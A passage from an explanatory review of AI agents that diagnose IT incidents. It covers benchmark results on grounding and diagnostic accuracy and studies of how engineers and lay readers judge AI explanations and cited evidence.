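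CoreSec reduced false positives to less than 1%, from 18% to 22% under the previous system, which added up weighted scores. Abstentions fell from 10% to 1.5%, mostly because engineers added telemetry that closed gaps in coverage. When CoreSec abstains, it stops automated repairs and gives the on-call engineer a list of the missing signals and the partially suspected components. Engineers told Gaikwad and Pandey that they preferred this to a confident wrong answer, which could take twenty minutes to disprove.

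These error rates may be biased because the engineers who determined the official causes could see CoreSec's answer. The old system's rate dates from before CoreSec, and nobody has yet run both systems on the same incidents. Repairs triggered by a wrong diagnosis also fell by 80%, which is harder to explain by bias in the official causes.

When early versions of CoreSec blamed a switch, an incident system would record the verdict and a neighbouring service would include it in a health summary. CoreSec then treated the summary as new evidence against the same switch, which sometimes hid unrelated failures for hours. An AI agent that writes incident narratives could create the same loop by storing its guesses in tickets, so its rules on source authority should exclude its own earlier conclusions.

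The main field results for an agent that uses language models come from Meta's Diviner, which has been used in several thousand incidents. A separate reviewing agent checks each proposed conclusion against the stored evidence and turns unsupported claims into questions for further investigation. If time runs out, Diviner returns a partial assessment that lists the gaps. People make all decisions about repairs.

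After each incident, a model compares Diviner's work with the cause that engineers established. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. Its grounding score averaged 80%, which does not mean that 80% of reports were free of unsupported claims. Groups whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for Diviner resolved incidents 52% faster with its help, while groups without such procedures reduced their resolution time by at most 10%. These comparisons are observational, so differences in staffing or incident types may explain part of the gain.

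Ghosh and colleagues also compared the same Claude model with and without Diviner's procedures, stored evidence and checks in a controlled test on past incidents. The full system found the exact cause 11 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 3 to 20) and took about half the time. Its grounding score was 3 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The version Meta uses in live operations scored 11 points higher for grounding than Claude alone, but it differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the evidence checks caused the improvement.

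## Can every claim be supported and the diagnosis still be wrong?

A narrative can pass every check on its quotations and tool records and still give the wrong cause. Logs and metrics show what happened and in what order, but a causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise. For example, blaming a release for an outage means claiming that the outage would not have happened without it. Ghosh and colleagues reported that Meta's Diviner missed the exact cause in more than half of the scored cases despite its high average grounding score.

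### One set of records, two causes

In this invented example, a web shop keeps its orders in a database on a single disk.

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Backup of the orders database started |
| 02:10 | Disk response time rose from 2 ms to 40 ms |
| 02:11 | Orders began to time out |

A model could write that the backup overloaded the disk and quote all three lines. But the lines fit a failing disk equally well, and the timing of the backup would then be a coincidence. To choose between the two causes, an engineer has to look for where their predictions differ.

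| Further observation | If the backup overloads the disk | If the disk is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of timeouts | Rises | Rises |
| Data read from the disk | Near the disk's limit | Well below the limit |
| The disk's error count | Steady | Rises |
| Response time after pausing the backup | Falls | Stays high |

More timeouts can't help decide between the causes, however many log lines the model quotes to show them. The disk's error count can.

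Ghosh and colleagues describe the same difficulty in real incidents at Meta, where servers suddenly rejected requests and their processes kept crashing. The cause could be a failure in another service, test traffic, a software change or incompatible requests. A software change that coincided with an incident made that explanation more likely but did not prove it. *OOM-RL II* (2026) similarly argues that, in systems built by AI agents, knowing which software ran does not establish what effect it had.

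The record that would decide the diagnosis may also be missing, for instance because nobody collects the disk's error count, or the writer may leave it out. A model that has already attributed the fault to the backup could omit a rising error count, and all its quotations would still be exact. Riddell and colleagues linked anchoring and selective evidence to wrong diagnoses. *SREGym* (2026), a test of agents on live systems, describes a run in which the agent repeatedly mentioned the password command behind the fault as a possible cause, but still gave memory as its diagnosis.

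### Correct diagnoses without the evidence

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored the diagnosis and the evidence separately. They introduced 57 types of fault into two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and saved the diagnostic tools' output for each of 754 cases. For every case, they listed the facts an investigation should establish, three on average, and allowed for alternative routes to the same conclusion. Eleven models then investigated the saved cases. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault.

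| Model | Application | Correct diagnosis | Complete evidence | Correct, but evidence incomplete | Wrong, but evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Train tickets | 68% | 40% | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Shop | 42% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Train tickets | 25% | 39% | 3.9% | 18.1% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses in the shop lacked part of the evidence. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, gave the wrong diagnosis in about four in ten of the shop cases where its tools had returned all the required facts. In each of those cases, it could have quoted every required fact to support its wrong diagnosis.

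The researchers read 100 investigations in which one of three models had reached the right answer on incomplete evidence. In 73, the model had stopped at an error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several faults. In the other five, it had established the cause in a valid way that the answer key didn't list.

In one case, an agent correctly blamed a wrong database port. The application was trying to reach the database on port 34001, and the agent confirmed that connections there failed. But it never looked up the port the database used, which was 3306. A stopped database could have caused the same failure.

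A wrong port can also mislead the agent itself. Wang and colleagues describe agents that test the connection to a service on a port the service doesn't use. The test fails, as it should, but the agent may treat the failure as a symptom of the incident and base a wrong diagnosis on it. The tool record is genuine and quoted exactly, but the agent's own query caused the failure. Software could catch this by comparing the tested port with the service's settings. The researchers don't report how often it happened.

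Collecting more evidence made diagnoses somewhat more accurate. In the train-ticket cases, moving GLM-5.1 from a simple ReAct loop to the Codex coding agent raised the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81%, but correct diagnoses rose only from 55% to 67%. With Codex, therefore, the agent had all the required evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong in at least 14% of cases.

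Even a correct diagnosis can come with a poor account of how the fault spread. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 investigations by nine kinds of agent. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90% of cases. In those cases, its F1 score for the links between affected services was only 0.67.

The researchers also studied 154 wrong diagnoses by one of these agents, using either Sonnet or Qwen3.5-Plus. The agent usually checked that the proposed cause came before the symptom, omitting this check in only 4% of the Sonnet diagnoses and 9% of the Qwen ones. But in 54% and 68% of them, respectively, it claimed that a problem had spread from one service to another without testing that link.

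### Lucky guesses in database failures

The conference paper *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027; released November 2026) reports a similar test on databases. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The cause is a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The error passes from there to the payments table, the revenue table and finally the dashboard.

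The accepted evidence consists of the three tables. Two measures compare it with what the agent opened:

evidence recall = accepted items opened ÷ all accepted items

evidence precision = accepted items opened ÷ all items opened

Suppose an agent opens the exchange-rate and payments tables and four unrelated ones. Its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 2/6, or 1/3. Kwok and colleagues call an answer a lucky guess if the agent names the right cause but its recall is below one half.

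Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, made 896 attempts. They named the right cause in 431, but 75 of those answers (17%) were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses made up 15% to 23% of correct answers, depending on the model, and this share did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

All 75 lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. None of the 105 correct answers about silent errors was a lucky guess. This is probably because error messages can reveal the cause. In a smaller trial, GPT-5 found the cause every time the fault was a renamed column, because the error message included the column's name. Of those answers, 92% counted as lucky guesses.

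The term "lucky guess" is harsh, since an error message is also evidence. The measure also accepts only one set of evidence per task, so it can count an agent as lucky even if the agent proved the cause with other evidence. The 17% is better read as the share of correct answers that the agent had not traced through the system.

Another trial shows that opening the right evidence isn't enough either. It used ten real complaints about reports that ran without errors but answered the wrong question. GPT-5 opened all the accepted evidence in all 20 of its runs and still blamed the wrong item in 30% of them. GPT-5-mini also opened all of it and blamed the wrong item in 55% of its runs.

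### Repairing a system without diagnosing it

A repair can work for the wrong reason, so its success doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) studied scientific agents using simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and three measurable traits. Each organism had one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on. An agent could run up to 31 experiments and had to commit to a diagnosis before it could try a repair.

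Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms in the main test, but Opus diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. All seven models repaired more organisms than they diagnosed, because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without removing it.

The same could happen in the web shop. Suppose the disk is failing but still works well enough until the backup adds to its load. Pausing the backup would bring the shop back and seem to confirm that the backup was the whole cause, while the disk went on failing. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, notes that several conditions can combine to cause an incident, so a diagnosis may need to name more than one cause.

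Missing evidence did not explain most of the agents' wrong diagnoses. For 43 of the study's 60 organisms, the first observations also fit at least one other fault that an available experiment could rule out. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but reached the correct diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same saved results with different amounts of help.

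| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| A full log, two possible causes and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| A full log and two possible causes | 51–74% |
| A full log only | 37–77% |

The models could interpret a decisive result and find one in a long log. They did much worse when they had to work out for themselves what each cause predicted. The weakest model scored 51%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two causes.

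The models were also poor at recognising inconclusive results. When both causes would have produced almost the same reading, they gave the correct answer, "undetermined", only 30% to 53% of the time. Usually they chose the cause whose predicted reading was numerically closer to the result. A model investigating the web shop could make the same mistake by treating a rise in timeouts as support for the backup theory.

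Successful agents tended to test the true cause in both directions, by raising and lowering the activity of the same gene. Agents were right in 71% of the sessions where they did this, compared with 4% where they tested only one direction and none where they never tested the true cause. This doesn't prove that two-way testing produced the right answers, because an agent that already suspected the right gene would have been more likely to test it thoroughly.

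The weakness may be smaller in real incidents. Because the genes were invented, the models couldn't use anything they had learned about them in training, whereas a model may already know how a failing disk behaves. Stronger models than these seven have also appeared since. Still, the results suggest making a model write down what each rival cause predicts before it chooses one. An engineer could then check the predictions as well as the quotations.

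### Changing the evidence to test the explanation

A counterfactual test changes one piece of evidence, leaves the rest alone and runs the model again. In the web shop example, a tester could add a record of a steady disk error count, then replace it with a rising one. The explanation should then put less weight on the backup and more on the disk. REPORT-OPS usually failed such tests.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models, tests whether a model's answer changes to the one that the edited text implies. A change alone is not enough to pass, because a model that answered at random would often change its answer, but rarely to the implied one.

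Models also change their answers after edits that should not matter, so the test needs a comparison with such edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that changing a patient's gender in 919 medical cases altered DeepSeek-R1's answers about as often as rewording a sentence did. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), repeated, irrelevant or reworded evidence changed 8.3% to 31.7% of the diagnoses that models made without extra safeguards.

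An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which researchers removed a family history of a rare muscle disease. This greatly weakened a Qwen model's preference for that disease but did not change its top diagnosis. The same edit changed the top diagnosis of another model, BioMistral. Checking only the final answer would have missed the effect on Qwen.

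Kwok and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hiding each piece of accepted evidence when the agent opened it. Only 2 of the 17 correct, well-supported answers changed. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere or may not have needed it. The researchers didn't repeat the runs with nothing hidden, so even those two changes could have been due to chance.

Counterfactual tests can show whether a model's explanation depends on a piece of evidence, but not whether the explanation is true. Suppose a model attributes every failure to whatever started just before it, which in one incident was a backup. If a tester deletes the line about the backup, the model will stop naming the backup as the cause, which is the correct response to that edit. The model would pass the test and still be wrong whenever the timing was a coincidence.

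### Which errors can quoting remove?

Quoting, together with a check of each quotation, deals with errors in how a narrative represents its evidence. Other errors need more investigation.

| Error | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| An invented log line or a miscopied number | Matching the quotation against the source |
| A real line that doesn't support the claim | A check of claim support |
| A real result from a badly aimed query | Comparing the query with the system's settings |
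| A rival cause that nobody considered | Listing rival causes and what each predicts |
| A deciding record that nobody consulted | A further query |
| Two causes that fit all the available records | An intervention on the system |

All these checks work less well if the telemetry is false, because a faulty sensor or an attacker who plants log lines can produce false entries that the narrative quotes accurately in support of a wrong diagnosis.

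Better investigation can raise accuracy. When Lu and colleagues added grounding and verification steps targeting the failures they had catalogued, the share of correct diagnoses rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and test.

Interventions provide stronger evidence than more log lines, but their results need careful interpretation. When engineers at Meta reversed a software change and the service did not recover, that was evidence against the change being the only cause, but it could still have been one of several. An intervention also changes the system and the evidence available later. In the web shop, the engineer should save the disk's readings before pausing the backup. If pausing it is too risky, the narrative should list both causes as possible and name the disk's error count as the next thing to check.

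## Do operators judge a narrative better when it shows its evidence?

Showing evidence can help readers catch errors in AI-written text, but its form matters a great deal. In one 2026 experiment, members of the public checked facts from news articles. Those who saw passages from the source caught about 80% of the wrong answers, while those who saw a model's explanation caught about 40%. Experiments with security analysts are few and small. No experiment yet seems to measure how accurately on-call engineers judge right and wrong narratives, how long they take and how often they accept the wrong ones.

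### What readers infer from wording and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from the text around it. The 301 participants, recruited online in the US, each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers. Most had no expert knowledge. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also computed the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

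The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1.

| Model | Questions | Model's computed confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal scores therefore contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. On the exam questions, readers mostly made the mistake of trusting the answers too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, the same as everyone else's.

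In a second experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". An operator might likewise find a long narrative more convincing even if the extra detail has nothing to do with the cause.

Hedges such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. To estimate what would happen if wording always matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In those cases, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve because they had no other way to find the right one. An engineer who reads "not sure" can run another query, so matched wording might help more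 during an incident, though the experiment could not test that.

### Citations that few people check

A citation can make an answer look better supported before anyone reads the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 members of the public ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Software found the citations by searching the web for the finished answer or, for some participants, took them at random from other people's questions.

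Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the paper's regression gives this claim little support. A valid citation added 0.39 points and a random one only about 0.13, and ratings varied so much that a gain as small as 0.13 could be due to chance. The analysis also treated ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every result look more precise than it is. The study is better evidence for a small effect of citations in general than for an effect of random ones.

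Participants could check a citation by holding the mouse over its number to reveal a web address. They did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Sceptical readers may have been more likely to check, as Ding and colleagues argue, or seeing the address may have made readers sceptical. People who uncovered a random citation did not trust later answers less, perhaps because an address reveals little about whether a page supports a claim. A narrative that cites "payments log, line 412" without showing the line gives an operator little more basis for judging the claim than a web address would.

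Checking sources seems to help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in a model's answers. Those who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, but some of them still relied on wrong answers.

### Source passages compared with explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of support for a model's answers. They asked 162 members of the public to check 15 answers that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were plausible but wrong, such as Alberta for a study that took place in Scotland. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that search software ranked closest to the answer, and a third saw a model's explanation.

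| Support | Time per correct judgment | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 s | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 s | 83% | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25 s | 81% | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the main danger of explanations, which is that readers accepted nearly every answer.

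The test's design made explanations less likely to help readers. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told readers that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Readers therefore expected an independent check but usually got a one-sided defence. Incident narratives have a similar weakness, since the model usually gives reasons for the cause it has chosen.

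However, readers who saw the three paragraphs also rejected about one right answer in six. Irons and colleagues suggest that this happened when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm the answer. For lists and summaries, accuracy was highest when readers had the whole article, but the difference from the three paragraphs was not statistically significant. A root cause usually depends on evidence from several places, so it is more like these harder answers than like a study's location.

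Evidence is less helpful when the model selects and presents it. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a model highlights the facts from a question that support its reasoning. People judged these answers about 25% faster than unhighlighted ones (47 seconds against 62). They recognised more of the right answers (84% against 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (only 55%). The paper estimates a net benefit because models are right more often than wrong. This may not hold for incidents, since GPT-5.5's first diagnosis was right only about half the time in tests by Huang and colleagues.

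Readers are more willing to look at evidence when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 members of the public eight claims to fact-check, each with a model's verdict and two documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked source links only 22% to 28% of the time.

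The tasks differed, so the window alone may not explain the gap. Warren and colleagues paid people to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, while Ding and colleagues only asked participants in their citation study to rate their trust. People also seem to have used explanations in place of some of the reading. Of those who received no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who received one.

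Participants used the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped.

These studies suggest that visible evidence can prompt readers to check an account, but can also make a wrong account more convincing. Readers are more likely to check when the source text is one click away and their job is to verify it. A bare citation, or a selection of supporting facts, can increase trust without prompting much scrutiny. Checking also helps only if the source can expose the error. An article about Scotland contradicts the answer "Alberta", but the log lines about the web shop's backup fit a failing disk just as well.

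### Security analysts and on-call engineers

The closest test with professionals is in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026). Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. Each person classified four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation. One kind, the "what if" explanation, stated what would change the recommendation, for instance that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

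| Measure | Confidence bar | Short prose | "What if" | Bar with optional prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first judgment | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Prose was the fastest to read, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The "what if" version produced better decisions but took more time and effort. These averages are rough, because a person who judges four alerts can score only in steps of 25%. The study also had no condition without an explanation, and it did not compare narratives with and without quoted evidence. Rajhans calls the reversals justified, but the measure counted any change of mind, even from right to wrong.

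The Google study by Kramer and colleagues is closer to the real task, but it measured how long analysts took to write or edit summaries. One analyst caught a plausible error in a draft, but the study doesn't show how many errors analysts would miss when reading a finished summary during an attack.

Other studies of security teams describe how analysts use AI tools or what they think of them. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months, and found that analysts used the models on demand to make sense of data and build context. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 practitioners, overreliance was a central concern. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports while the analyst makes the decision. Analysts chose whether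 to use it during a four-month trial, so any difference between users and non-users could come from who chose to use it rather than from the assistant itself. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners on how confidence displays affect decisions, but left running it for future work.

On-call engineers have some protection against a bad narrative if they check each command before running it, as the six engineers who discussed *ARGUS* with its designers do. Checking can catch a dangerous command, but a safe, valid command may still address the wrong cause. All six engineers worked for the organisation that developed the tool, so they may have judged it more favourably.

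Poor evidence can also discredit a correct diagnosis. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) tested a system on faults in Kubernetes. When the researchers blocked DNS, the model identified the right cause in all five runs at one setting but never cited the line that showed it. An engineer who followed its citations would have looked at the wrong component and might have rejected the right answer.

### Anchoring and time pressure

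Anchoring affects people as well as models, and reading a proposed cause first can trigger it. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined both in pathology, where AI improved people's performance overall. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make its effects worse. If the same holds for outages, engineers in a hurry may not follow wrong narratives more often, but those who do may end up further from the right answer.

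One countermeasure, called cognitive forcing, has people make their own judgment before they see the model's. An on-call tool could show the telemetry first and reveal the model's proposed cause only after the engineer has proposed one. This would slow the response, and Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn in *ContextBuddy* (2025) that delaying recommendations can make experienced analysts rely on AI too little.

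### Contrary evidence and a visible "unknown"

Researchers have tested showing source text beside a claim mainly with lay readers, and the results for contrary evidence are mixed. ContextBuddy shows evidence for and against each type of network attack and recommends none of them. In a trial with 13 non-experts, the version that suggested relevant information once, at the start, improved accuracy by 21% and cut the time per alert by 24%. But the tool also selects which information to show, so the trial does not establish that the contrary evidence alone caused the gains. The tool's evidence consists of scores for features of network traffic, not a written narrative.

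Warren and colleagues tested explanations closer to prose. One pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim and how this affected the model's certainty. Explanation type made no statistically significant difference to reliance. People used 32% of the wrong verdicts with this explanation, 39% with an ordinary one and 36% with none. Some readers found the explanation of agreement and conflict contradictory and confusing. A narrative that lists conflicting lines may therefore also need to make clear which rival cause each line supports.

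Rajhans recommends showing contrary evidence and saying when the model is unsure, for example by noting that data is sparse, but did not test either separately. The closest evidence on showing an "unknown" is the effect that "I am not sure" had on lay readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Those readers still got an answer, whereas an "unknown" in the root cause field would leave the operator without one.

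*PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments in which removing direct answers or marking uncertain words reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them rely on the right answers. An "unknown" is probably more useful when it comes with the next check to run, as in CoreSec's list of missing signals, but this also needs testing with operators.
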